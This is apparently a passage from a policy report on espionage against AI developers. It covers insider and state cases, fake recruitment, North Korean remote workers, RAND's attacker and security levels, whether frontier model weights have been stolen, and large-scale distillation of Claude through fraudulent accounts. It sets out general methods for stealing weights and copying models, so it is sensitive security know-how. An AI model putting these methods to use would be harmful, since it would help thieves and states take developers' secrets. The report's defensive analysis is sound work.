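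In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets, since thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but such wide access is a real weakness because any one of those employees could steal the files.

Under American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Ding had this intent or knowledge, but not that anyone in Beijing had asked him to steal the secrets. He seems to have acted more like an ambitious founder seeking Chinese backing than an agent with a handler.

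### Twitter, where a jury found a foreign agent

Saudi Arabia's use of Twitter employees is a proven case of a state recruiting a technology company's staff as spies, although the secrets concerned the company's users. According to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, representatives of the Saudi government and royal family persuaded two employees to look up private account details between November 2014 and May 2015. They wanted users' email addresses, birth dates and the IP addresses they had logged in from. These details could have helped to identify and find some users who had criticised the royal family.

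A go-between arranged meetings and passed messages. The Twitter employees used their own staff logins and received cash, a luxury watch and other benefits. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships for the Middle East, a job that doesn't sound sensitive. In 2022 a jury found him guilty on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent without registering, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

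The other employee was charged but never stood trial, so the allegations against him remain unproven. Prosecutors say that when Twitter's managers confronted him about the user accounts he had accessed, he asked the go-between and others for help, left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way. The confrontation alerted him while he was still free to seek refuge with a foreign government.

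A go-between offering a watch and some cash could just as easily approach an engineer with access to a training recipe. But the Saudi officials needed only a few facts about each user, which any clerk could pass on. To use a training recipe, they would also have needed people who could understand it.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 a routine sweep of OpenAI's offices found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say company leaders met government officials and discussed unpublished research there. OpenAI added a camera, which filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, entering the room and looking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

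The footage from 5 October shows Alfozan checking behind the television, and the room had no camera when someone installed the device, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Some later reports say the footage shows him planting the recorder that day, which can't be right if OpenAI found it on 30 September.

The complaint also describes reconnaissance by someone already inside. Alfozan had no authority to use the room, but cameras elsewhere in the building recorded him near it about half a dozen times in September. Prosecutors say he repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about the company's addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars. An outsider could not have asked those questions. He also left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room, which a trained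 intelligence officer would be unlikely to do.

Prosecutors have since added to their allegations. The San Francisco Focal's *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of meeting recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and subject. Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded material to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

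Four days after the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That early statement, like similar ones after the breaches, can cover only what the company's logs would show, not what people said in the room. If the recordings contain what prosecutors suspect, OpenAI would have lost algorithmic insights, the kind of secret that led Brass-Gershovich and colleagues to add indoor surveillance to RAND's list of methods.

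Nothing published so far shows that a state directed the recording. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offence, intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and they have not said what he meant to do with the recordings.

Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) describes Alfozan's Saudi connections. He was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family, who tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He had one-way tickets there for 12 October. After the arrest, a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave sooner, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his full bail.

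His lawyers reply that he bought the original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, that the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he was weeks away from becoming an American citizen.

The connections are consistent with a government that had commissioned the recordings, or with one that wanted to hire a talented citizen and then looked after his family when he got into trouble. The royal's offers fit the second explanation rather better, since an intelligence service with a source inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay there. Alfozan may also have hoped to bring useful knowledge to the new venture, much as Ding did with his start-up, whether or not anyone had asked for it. Evidence that he sent the recordings to someone would do more to settle the matter than further evidence of whom he knew.

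Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, then agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to put up half, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to Holcman's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted $1 million bail* (2026).

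Tse was describing the evidence in front of him at a bail hearing, which decides whether a defendant is likely to flee, not whether he is guilty. The defence had told him that prosecutors admitted finding nothing new to show theft of trade secrets or work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 25 November they asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date. Alfozan's lawyer says he has complied with every condition of his release.

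### Recruitment by job advertisement

In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) accused China's military intelligence services of placing thousands of job advertisements to attract people with access to sensitive information. Such advertisements let recruits come forward themselves, whereas the Saudi go-between at Twitter had to approach people one by one. The accusation came in the agencies' first joint bulletin of its kind, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

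The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, the Canadian edition of the bulletin, describes how an intelligence officer, or someone working for one, poses as a recruiter for a consultancy, think tank or personnel firm outside China. The recruiter advertises for an analyst of foreign policy or defence on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then ranks the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive information.

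Any interview takes place online. The recruiter may ask applicants whom they know in government or, if they serve in the armed forces, what their unit does. Applicants then write a trial report on a fairly harmless subject, such as China's trade relations.

The recruiter waits until then to explain that the client needs more privileged information, and at some point the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app. The writer earns from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, with higher payments for more sensitive ones. The money often comes from the account of someone the writer has never met.

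Recruiters ask little of the applicant at any one step. By the time a request is plainly improper, the applicant has already taken money and would have to admit that to report the recruiter. Some applicants may never learn whom they work for. The Canadian guidance says recruiters may hide their affiliation so that recruits can plausibly deny knowing it.

The advertisement also saves the spy much of the reconnaissance. Applicants send résumés that explain in detail why they would know the answers, including things they might not put on a public profile. They also have a good reason to keep quiet about the exchange, since few people tell their employer that they are looking for other work. A security team that counts suspicious messages would not detect the exchange.

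The agencies' list of people at risk covers holders of security clearances, military personnel, and people with indirect access to government information, such as academics, journalists and think-tank employees. It does not name AI staff, but the bulletin's broader phrase, anyone with access to "classified or privileged information", could include an AI researcher, and the Canadian guidance mentions sensitive positions in the private sector. However, the advertisements the agencies describe are for defence and foreign-policy analysts, and the fees would tempt few engineers at a leading AI company.

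A spy targeting AI staff would have to use a different lure. A generous job offer or a paid consulting call would be more plausible, and researchers expect to talk about past work in a technical interview. This is an inference from the method, and the bulletin contains no such case.

China's foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely fabricated" and described the Five Eyes as the world's largest intelligence network. The agencies say they have identified people who did this work, some of whom lost their jobs or clearances or faced prosecution, but the bulletin gives no numbers. In 2025 the US Justice Department brought related charges against two men, accusing them of helping Chinese intelligence with a cash payment at a hidden drop and with efforts to recruit members of the US military.

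### Applicants who aren't who they say they are

A state can have its own agent apply for a job at an AI developer instead of recruiting an existing employee. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Anthropic also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure people after they join.

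Unlike most of the risks in the filing, this one has already happened. But the sentence leaves out who the applicants were, how many there were and whether Anthropic hired any of them. Some of the applicants could have been ordinary fraudsters seeking a salary.

North Korea runs the best-documented false-applicant scheme. Its workers apply for remote technology jobs under stolen, borrowed or invented identities. When a company hires one, it mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running, often alongside dozens of others. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, so they appear to be logging in from an American home. The accomplice also handles the salary, most of which ends up with the North Korean government.

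In July 2025 a judge sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for hosting such laptops. Her part of the scheme involved 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million over about three years. That is roughly $55,000 a company, which looks like several months' pay rather than the price of a valuable secret.

In a December 2024 indictment, prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over two firms that employed at least 130 workers and earned at least $88 million in about six years. The firms' managers allegedly told the workers to bring in at least $10,000 a month each. If all 130 had worked for the whole period, $88 million would be about $9,400 a month per person, close to that target.

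The workers' main aim was therefore pay, but they sometimes took secrets too. The same indictment alleges that some stole their employers' source code and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid. The FBI warned in January 2025 that such extortion was becoming more common and often happened after a company had discovered the worker. In June 2025 prosecutors described a more serious case, in which someone in the scheme took files covered by military export controls from a Californian contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

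KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise phishing, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who turned out to be a North Korean using a false identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, using a photograph altered with AI. His new laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security staff cut the laptop off within about half an hour and said that he had reached no company data.

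AI is also making these jobs easier to get and keep. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to prepare applications, pass technical interviews and do the work, although some seemed unable to write basic code without it. The scheme is now less limited by training, which used to take years for each worker.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat placing an agent in a job as an expensive method, but North Korea makes money from it because the victim pays the agent's wages. Unlike Ding, North Korea's workers are already under a government's control, so one who joined an AI developer to earn a salary could be ordered to spy the same day.

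However, the scheme works best for ordinary remote programming jobs, where nobody expects to meet a new colleague. Most vacancies at the leading American AI developers are in San Francisco, and an impostor who has to work in the office needs a far better cover than a borrowed identity and a laptop in Arizona.

### Palantir and Nvidia

The Financial Times named the OpenAI recorder in November 2026 alongside cases at Palantir and Nvidia. The Palantir and Nvidia cases both concern outsiders who allegedly got close to someone on the inside, rather than spying by an employee or a false applicant.

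American prosecutors have charged a Russian, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of Russia, stalking and document fraud. They do not name the company whose employees he allegedly targeted, but news reports identify it as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software that Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) describes dossiers on employees and their families, electronic surveillance, and a pursuit of nearly 30 miles that ended when the woman he was following found a police car. An FBI official said that the Russian government had recruited, directed and funded him. He was recruited on Telegram, a messaging service.

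The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as 'Foreign Agent'* (2026) reports that prosecutors call this "a state-sponsored operation to target and harass employees" in retaliation for the company's help to Ukraine. The alleged motive is therefore intimidation, but D'iu also photographed laptop screens on café tables near the company's Palo Alto offices. This is an old way of stealing information, and it requires no access to anyone's systems.

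According to *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026), D'iu has been in custody since his first court appearance on 2 November, and no jury has heard the evidence. If prosecutors are right, a state can watch a company's staff in the street for little more than the cost of one recruit and a plane ticket. A spy could also use a dossier on an employee's family to threaten the employee.

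Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use to train their models. The Nvidia case rests on a New York Times report from October 2026 that American officials had concluded an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had developed a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), which summarises the story. Officials were already looking into whether she had steered Nvidia's chips to China.

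The newspaper also reported that officials had briefed President Trump, who chose not to act. An intelligence conclusion is not a charge, and outsiders can't test it. Even if it is correct, what she could have learned from Huang would concern Nvidia's business and its dealings with Washington more than any AI developer's models. In a separate case, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over the illegal sale of AI servers to China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes this as smuggling, and the case involves no accusation of spying.

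The Nvidia allegations have revived an old complaint about how governments help companies counter foreign spies. Military investigators say they assist firms, but some executives find the relationship one-sided, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*.

### Motive, access and evidence of state direction

| Case | Apparent motive | Access | Evidence that a state directed it |
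|---|---|---|---|
| Google files, 2022–23 | His own start-up | Ordinary access to internal documents | Weak: the jury found that he meant to benefit China, which is different from taking orders |
| Twitter user data, 2014–15 | Cash and gifts | Staff logins | Strong: a jury convicted one employee as a foreign agent |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Unknown | Entry to the building, but no right to use the room | Contacts, plane tickets and a bail offer; no charge of acting for a state |
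| Fake consultancies' job advertisements | Fees for reports | Whatever the applicant knows | Assessment by five countries' agencies; China denies it |
| North Korean remote workers | Wages for the state, sometimes extortion | Remote accounts and company laptops | Strong: several criminal cases |
| Anthropic's false applicants | Not public | None, unless the company hired one | Not public |
| Palantir staff, 2026 | Retaliation over Ukraine, prosecutors say | None: he was an outsider | A charge that no court has tested |
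| Nvidia's chief executive | Information for Beijing, officials say | A personal relationship | Officials' conclusion, as reported by a newspaper |

The evidence of state direction is strongest where the state wanted something other than AI technology. Saudi Arabia wanted the identities of its critics, and North Korea wanted money. In the two cases that involve a frontier developer's own secrets, at Google and OpenAI, nobody has shown that a government gave orders.

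That may mean that states have seldom tried, but it may also reflect whom the police can catch. An insider with a government's help can be on a plane within a day, as the Twitter employee allegedly was, while one working alone has to arrange their own escape. Court cases therefore overrepresent lone insiders, and the table probably understates the role of states, though nobody can tell by how much.

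The cases also suggest that money and career matter more than ideology. Ding wanted to run a company, Abouammo took bribes, and the people who answer the fake advertisements want paid work. Most employees who want money or a better career will never steal anything, so motive is a poor way to identify a thief in advance.

Access better explains why the known losses have been documents and conversations, not weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that one employee in 2,000 steals secrets in any given year. A company with 4,000 staff should then expect two thieves a year, and both could take any secret that all staff can read. If only 80 of the staff can reach the weights, the chance that a thief is among them is about 4 per cent a year.

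That arithmetic holds only for people who turn thief by chance. A state that recruits on purpose would start with the 80.

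## Have the weights of a frontier model been stolen, and how hard would it be?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights from the company that trained it. The nearest cases are leaks of models that developers had already given to other people, which required no break-in at the developer. RAND counted at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two", citing reports on Meta and the French developer Mistral. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the files online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked one of its models. Neither company could get the files back.

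### Why the silence proves little

A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer learns of the theft only if its systems logged the copying and someone understood the log, or if the copy turns up elsewhere. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came to light because people posted the files publicly. Criminals who stole weights would probably sell or publish them too, so the lack of known sales or further leaks is fair evidence that criminals haven't succeeded. But a state would be more likely to run its copy on a closed network, where no outsider would see it.

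An early theft might also have gone undetected so far. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and companies have only been training models worth a major state operation for a few years.

Those who discover a theft may not disclose it. When Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, it said they had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. Only a few of those companies ever confirmed being targeted. Governments may also keep a theft secret, because an agency that learned of it by reading a foreign service's messages would reveal its source by announcing it. Stock-market rules now push listed developers towards disclosure, but they allow delays for national security.

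The absence of public reports may be only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because nobody knows how often such thefts become public. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. If the public would have heard about such a theft by now in one case out of four, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 16 per cent. If the public would have heard in four cases out of five, the estimate should fall to about 5 per cent.

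### What RAND thinks each attacker could do

Because the record contains so little, the feasibility scores in RAND's 2024 study are still the best public guide to how hard a theft would be. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack methods probably out of reach for amateurs, professional hackers, criminal gangs and lone insiders (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for states (OC4 or OC5). Someone without a state's resources might therefore manage up to 30 of the methods. "Feasible" here means any score above the minimum of 1 out of 5, which is a low bar.

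RAND also used the scores to draw up its lists of defences, assigning each defence to the lowest level of attacker that had some chance of success with the method it blocks. The lists therefore give a rough idea of which methods become feasible at each level.

| Grade | Broad routes that the matching level of defence is the first to address seriously |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Weak passwords and out-of-date software |
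| OC2 | Deceptive emails, stray copies of the weights, lax control of visitors |
| OC3 | Insiders, suppliers, devices planted on the premises |
| OC4 | Eavesdropping on equipment, stocks of unknown software flaws, influence through investors |
| OC5 | Tampering by makers of hardware and software, faint signals from isolated machines, pressure on senior staff |

The picture is only rough, because the researchers also added measures so that the weights would stay safe if one safeguard failed.

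The scores are for attacks on SL1 defences. A frontier developer is better protected than that, so a single operation against it should succeed less often than the scores suggest. But each score is for one attempt, and a state can make many. If each operation had a 10 per cent chance of success and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten would succeed. In practice, a defence that stops the first attempt will often stop the next, so the real chance would be lower.

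RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed far more about physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers and human intelligence. On defence, they ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it called SL5, its highest security level, "currently not possible". A company that sells access to a model has to connect at least one copy of it to the internet, directly or through other machines. RAND suggested keeping all the other copies on isolated networks and developing special hardware for the copies that serve customers.

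Those judgements date from mid-2024, and AI has since made hacking easier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises Anthropic's view that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a policy essay, says the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours now.

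RAND grades attackers partly by headcount and expertise, and AI agents can supply some of both. The 2024 scores are therefore probably too low for weaker attackers using software methods. They may be less outdated for methods that need officers on the ground, control of a supplier or the power to intercept communications, which AI agents don't provide. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

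### What the companies say they can withstand

Anthropic's 2025 policy did not cover targeted attacks by states, insiders with access to the weights, or insiders recruited by a state. Anthropic justified leaving out the strongest outside attackers by saying it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That was reasonable for a model whose main danger was helping people with little training to make weapons. It is much less convincing for models that can find serious flaws in widely used software, an ability that a state's hackers would value.

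Anthropic has since conceded much of this. In its August 2026 risk report, the company still treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who use previously unknown flaws, as outside the scope of its safeguards. But according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, it admitted that it was not protecting Claude Opus 4 and more capable models well enough. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

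Faisal was summarising a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter said that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House's National Security Council, has studied both companies' security and said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies should have to do much more. The Financial Times story was about the danger of theft and did not report that one had taken place.

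Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic's objection is serious because an outside assessor can see which measures a company has announced but can't test whether they work, so the ratings could be too high or too low. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at about SL3, but credits Anthropic with one measure from the SL4 list, a block on unapproved software. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data nearly meet another, but SL4 requires hardware to enforce them and Anthropic relies on its network.

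Anthropic and its critics agree that the company can't promise to stop a state that singles it out. They disagree about whether it has fully reached SL3, the security level meant to protect against criminal gangs and ordinary insiders.

An earlier dispute was about who counts as an insider. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that weights are only as safe as the data centres that hold them. He pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude. Although Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, an executive at one of these companies could order a team to copy the weights from machines the company controls.

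Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, answered that the company applied the same protections in the cloud as elsewhere and had made no exceptions. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope, because people with authorised access at a partner counted as insiders. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three would attempt it within a year.

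Habryka thought Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise, while he and others had read the policy as excluding 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but he agreed to push for clearer wording. A cloud company is still unlikely to attack Anthropic, since being discovered would harm it more than the weights would benefit it. The larger concern is that a foreign service could recruit someone at a cloud company as easily as someone at Anthropic, and Anthropic would be less likely to notice.

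OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires extra security for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, or is likely to, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes the framework for giving little detail on what the extra measures would be or when they would start. The rule could also miss some models that a thief would especially want, because developers keep versions without safeguards for research, and such a version can be more dangerous than the public one without being Critical.

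In the 2025 revision of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended security at roughly RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. In its own 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect a model with critical risks against theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Outsiders can't check whether Meta has kept that promise, because Meta didn't specify which attackers the protection should stop.

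A target also means little if the company carries on after missing it. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines.

### Copying a model by questioning it

A rival can gain some of the benefits of stealing a model's weights through distillation. It sends the model many questions and tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of use.

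In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot also targeted Claude's tool use, while DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to train its own model on the grades.

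The accounts belonged to commercial resellers, who sold access without revealing who their customers were. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. RAND's SL3 list includes a limit on queries per set of credentials, which does little against a customer with thousands of accounts.

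OpenAI and Google made similar complaints at about the same time. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had hidden behind other companies' services to get around its restrictions. Google reported attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models.

Just Security acknowledges that it is hard to judge from outside how much the copiers gained. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. But developers use far less data in the later stages of training, when they teach a model to reason, write code and follow instructions. For those stages, 16 billion tokens of answers from a better model would be a very large supply.

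In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic named, and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. They also allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

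Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes one that OpenAI lets anyone download. These slips are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates and models, but they don't refute its main charge, which three American developers had already made from their own records.

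The advisory includes no reply from the six companies. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, which neither admits nor rebuts the allegations. Just Security also raises an awkward objection to its own case, that American developers trained their models on material scraped from the internet, often without its owners' permission.

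NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for unusual patterns of use, share information with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers would spoil a copier's training data, but a developer that suspected the wrong customer would be quietly selling that customer a worse product. Martindale points out that a company can get around these measures by buying records of other people's conversations with a model. The developer then sees only ordinary customers.

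### Does distillation make theft less likely?

Distillation probably makes theft less appealing to a company that wants to sell a competitive product, because distilling requires neither an insider nor a way to move terabytes out of a guarded network. The legal risk is also smaller. Stealing weights would clearly be a crime and would cause a diplomatic crisis, whereas Just Security considers it unsettled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets and finds that companies caught distilling have faced no meaningful consequences.

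Stolen weights also become outdated quickly. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, so a thief who already had access to China's best models would gain a lead of about that length. To keep the lead, the thief would have to steal again, whereas a distiller can start on each new model the day it goes on sale.

But distillers can copy only models they can query, and companies often keep their most capable models for internal use or offer them only to a few vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Safeguards also limit what distillers can copy from public models. If Claude refuses to help with a weapon, a distiller learns nothing about weapons from the refusal, whereas a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Distillation also requires enough chips and good engineers to train another model,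 which a small state may lack even if it could afford to run a stolen one.

A developer with stolen weights could also use them for distillation, querying the model without limits, bans or doctored answers and training its own models on the results. This makes weights more valuable to the companies that are best at distillation. Better defences against distillation could also make theft more attractive, because blocking fraudulent accounts makes the alternatives look better. Most rivals would respond by distilling someone else's model or buying records of conversations, but one with a cooperative intelligence service might ask it for help stealing the weights.

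An intelligence service has the least reason to settle for distillation. It may want a model for hacking that answers every request, or a copy to study for weaknesses before its own country's adversaries put the original to military use. A stolen copy would also let it work in secret, since questions sent to a developer's servers, even through a reseller, reveal what the service is working on.

The research that AI companies keep secret gives foreign intelligence services another reason to steal from them. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects communications and finance, according to Faisal. Even extensive questioning of a public model is unlikely to recover a result that the company has deliberately withheld. A service that wanted it would have to steal the research or the model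 that produced it, or repeat the work itself.

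## Would publishing less and training staff reduce the risk?

Publishing less and training staff are both aimed at the start of an espionage operation, before the spy has gained access to anything. Publishing less makes it harder to find the right employee to approach, and training should make that employee more likely to ignore the approach or report it. A company can do either without rebuilding any systems, but most of these measures achieve little. An easy way to report suspicious messages probably does more good than any of them.

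### Job advertisements and profiles

The name of a security product is the easiest thing to cut from a job advertisement. An employer can ask for experience with tools that monitor staff devices, which will still attract people who know the product it uses, and then ask about that product at interview. But old advertisements survive in Epoch AI's archive and on recruitment sites, so cutting the name hides only what the company buys from now on.

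Other details in job advertisements are harder to drop, such as the exact harms Anthropic names to attract the right specialists. The public would also learn less from vaguer advertisements, including about gaps in a company's safety staff, which outsiders have good reason to know about.

Vaguer profiles help less than one might expect. In the earlier invented example, the spy's list held 166 names, 48 of them people with access to the weights. If the company asks everyone to write less and half of the matching profiles stop matching, the list shrinks to 83 names, but 24 of those people have access, so the share with access is still 29 per cent.

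If only the people with access write less, the share of the spy's targets who have access falls to 17 per cent, and the spy needs about six attempts to reach one of them instead of three or four. Giving people with and without access the same job title protects those with access more, because the spy then needs about nine attempts on the earlier figures.

Employees who disclose little about their work can also be identified through their colleagues. According to *Espionage and LinkedIn* (2019), an article from the risk-intelligence company RANE, intelligence officers who have found a few people on a project can look through their co-workers for others who were less explicit. Edwards and colleagues showed that a program can link an employee's profiles across several social networks, so a detail an engineer removes from one profile may still appear on another.

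People use profiles to find their next job, so a strict rule would make that harder for staff and might put off recruits. The company could instead ask them to leave out only the names of internal systems and suppliers, and any mention of access to the weights. This would have almost no effect on their job prospects.

### Home addresses and other personal data

Data brokers collect and sell personal details such as home addresses, private phone numbers and relatives' names. A spy can use these to frighten an employee's family or to contact an employee without going through the company's filters, as the hackers did when they emailed OpenAI staff at their personal addresses.

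California, where most of the leading American developers' jobs are, has made it easier to remove personal data from brokers. Its Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to every broker registered with the state, and brokers had to start acting on the requests in August 2026. The law does not cover public records, such as property deeds, or data from breaches, and it can't recall copies that brokers have already sold.

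Removing employees' personal information from data brokers would do little to stop a state that can steal hotel records. It helps more against criminals and harassers, who are more likely to buy the information they need. It requires a small fee or an hour or two of each employee's time, and it does not hinder science or outside scrutiny.

### Papers and talks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the review of papers, blog posts and online profiles at level 4 of their five levels for protecting insights, the level meant to withstand ordinary operations by leading states. They put security awareness training at level 2. A company below level 3 therefore has other measures to put in place first, although it could still adopt a cheap form of review early.

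Review can keep a method secret only until somebody else discovers it or works it out from the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period the insight's shelf life, and think it may last only weeks for some ideas and years for others. Review is therefore most valuable for methods that can't be seen in the product and that rivals are unlikely to discover soon, but reviewers have to guess which methods those are.

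Review doesn't cover conversation, which worried the experts in that study at least as much as documents did. A reviewer can approve a researcher's slides but not the researcher's answers to questions afterwards or remarks at dinner. The study's level 5 is meant to close this gap by forbidding staff to discuss protected insights outside approved places. It also restricts their travel and may require them to live on site.

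Few researchers would accept such a life. Even ordinary review can drive some away, because researchers build their reputations on publications, and a company that blocks many papers will lose some of its researchers to one that doesn't. Most experts on both sides of the debate over these measures agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense.

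Publishing less can also weaken outside scrutiny. A paper about a model's dangerous behaviour may embarrass the company as well as inform a spy, and a reviewer who can block it for security reasons could also block it to avoid embarrassment. A company can limit that risk by letting reviewers remove only certain kinds of detail that readers don't need in order to check a result, such as alarm thresholds, the names of internal systems and the names of the people who run them.

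### What trials of phishing training found

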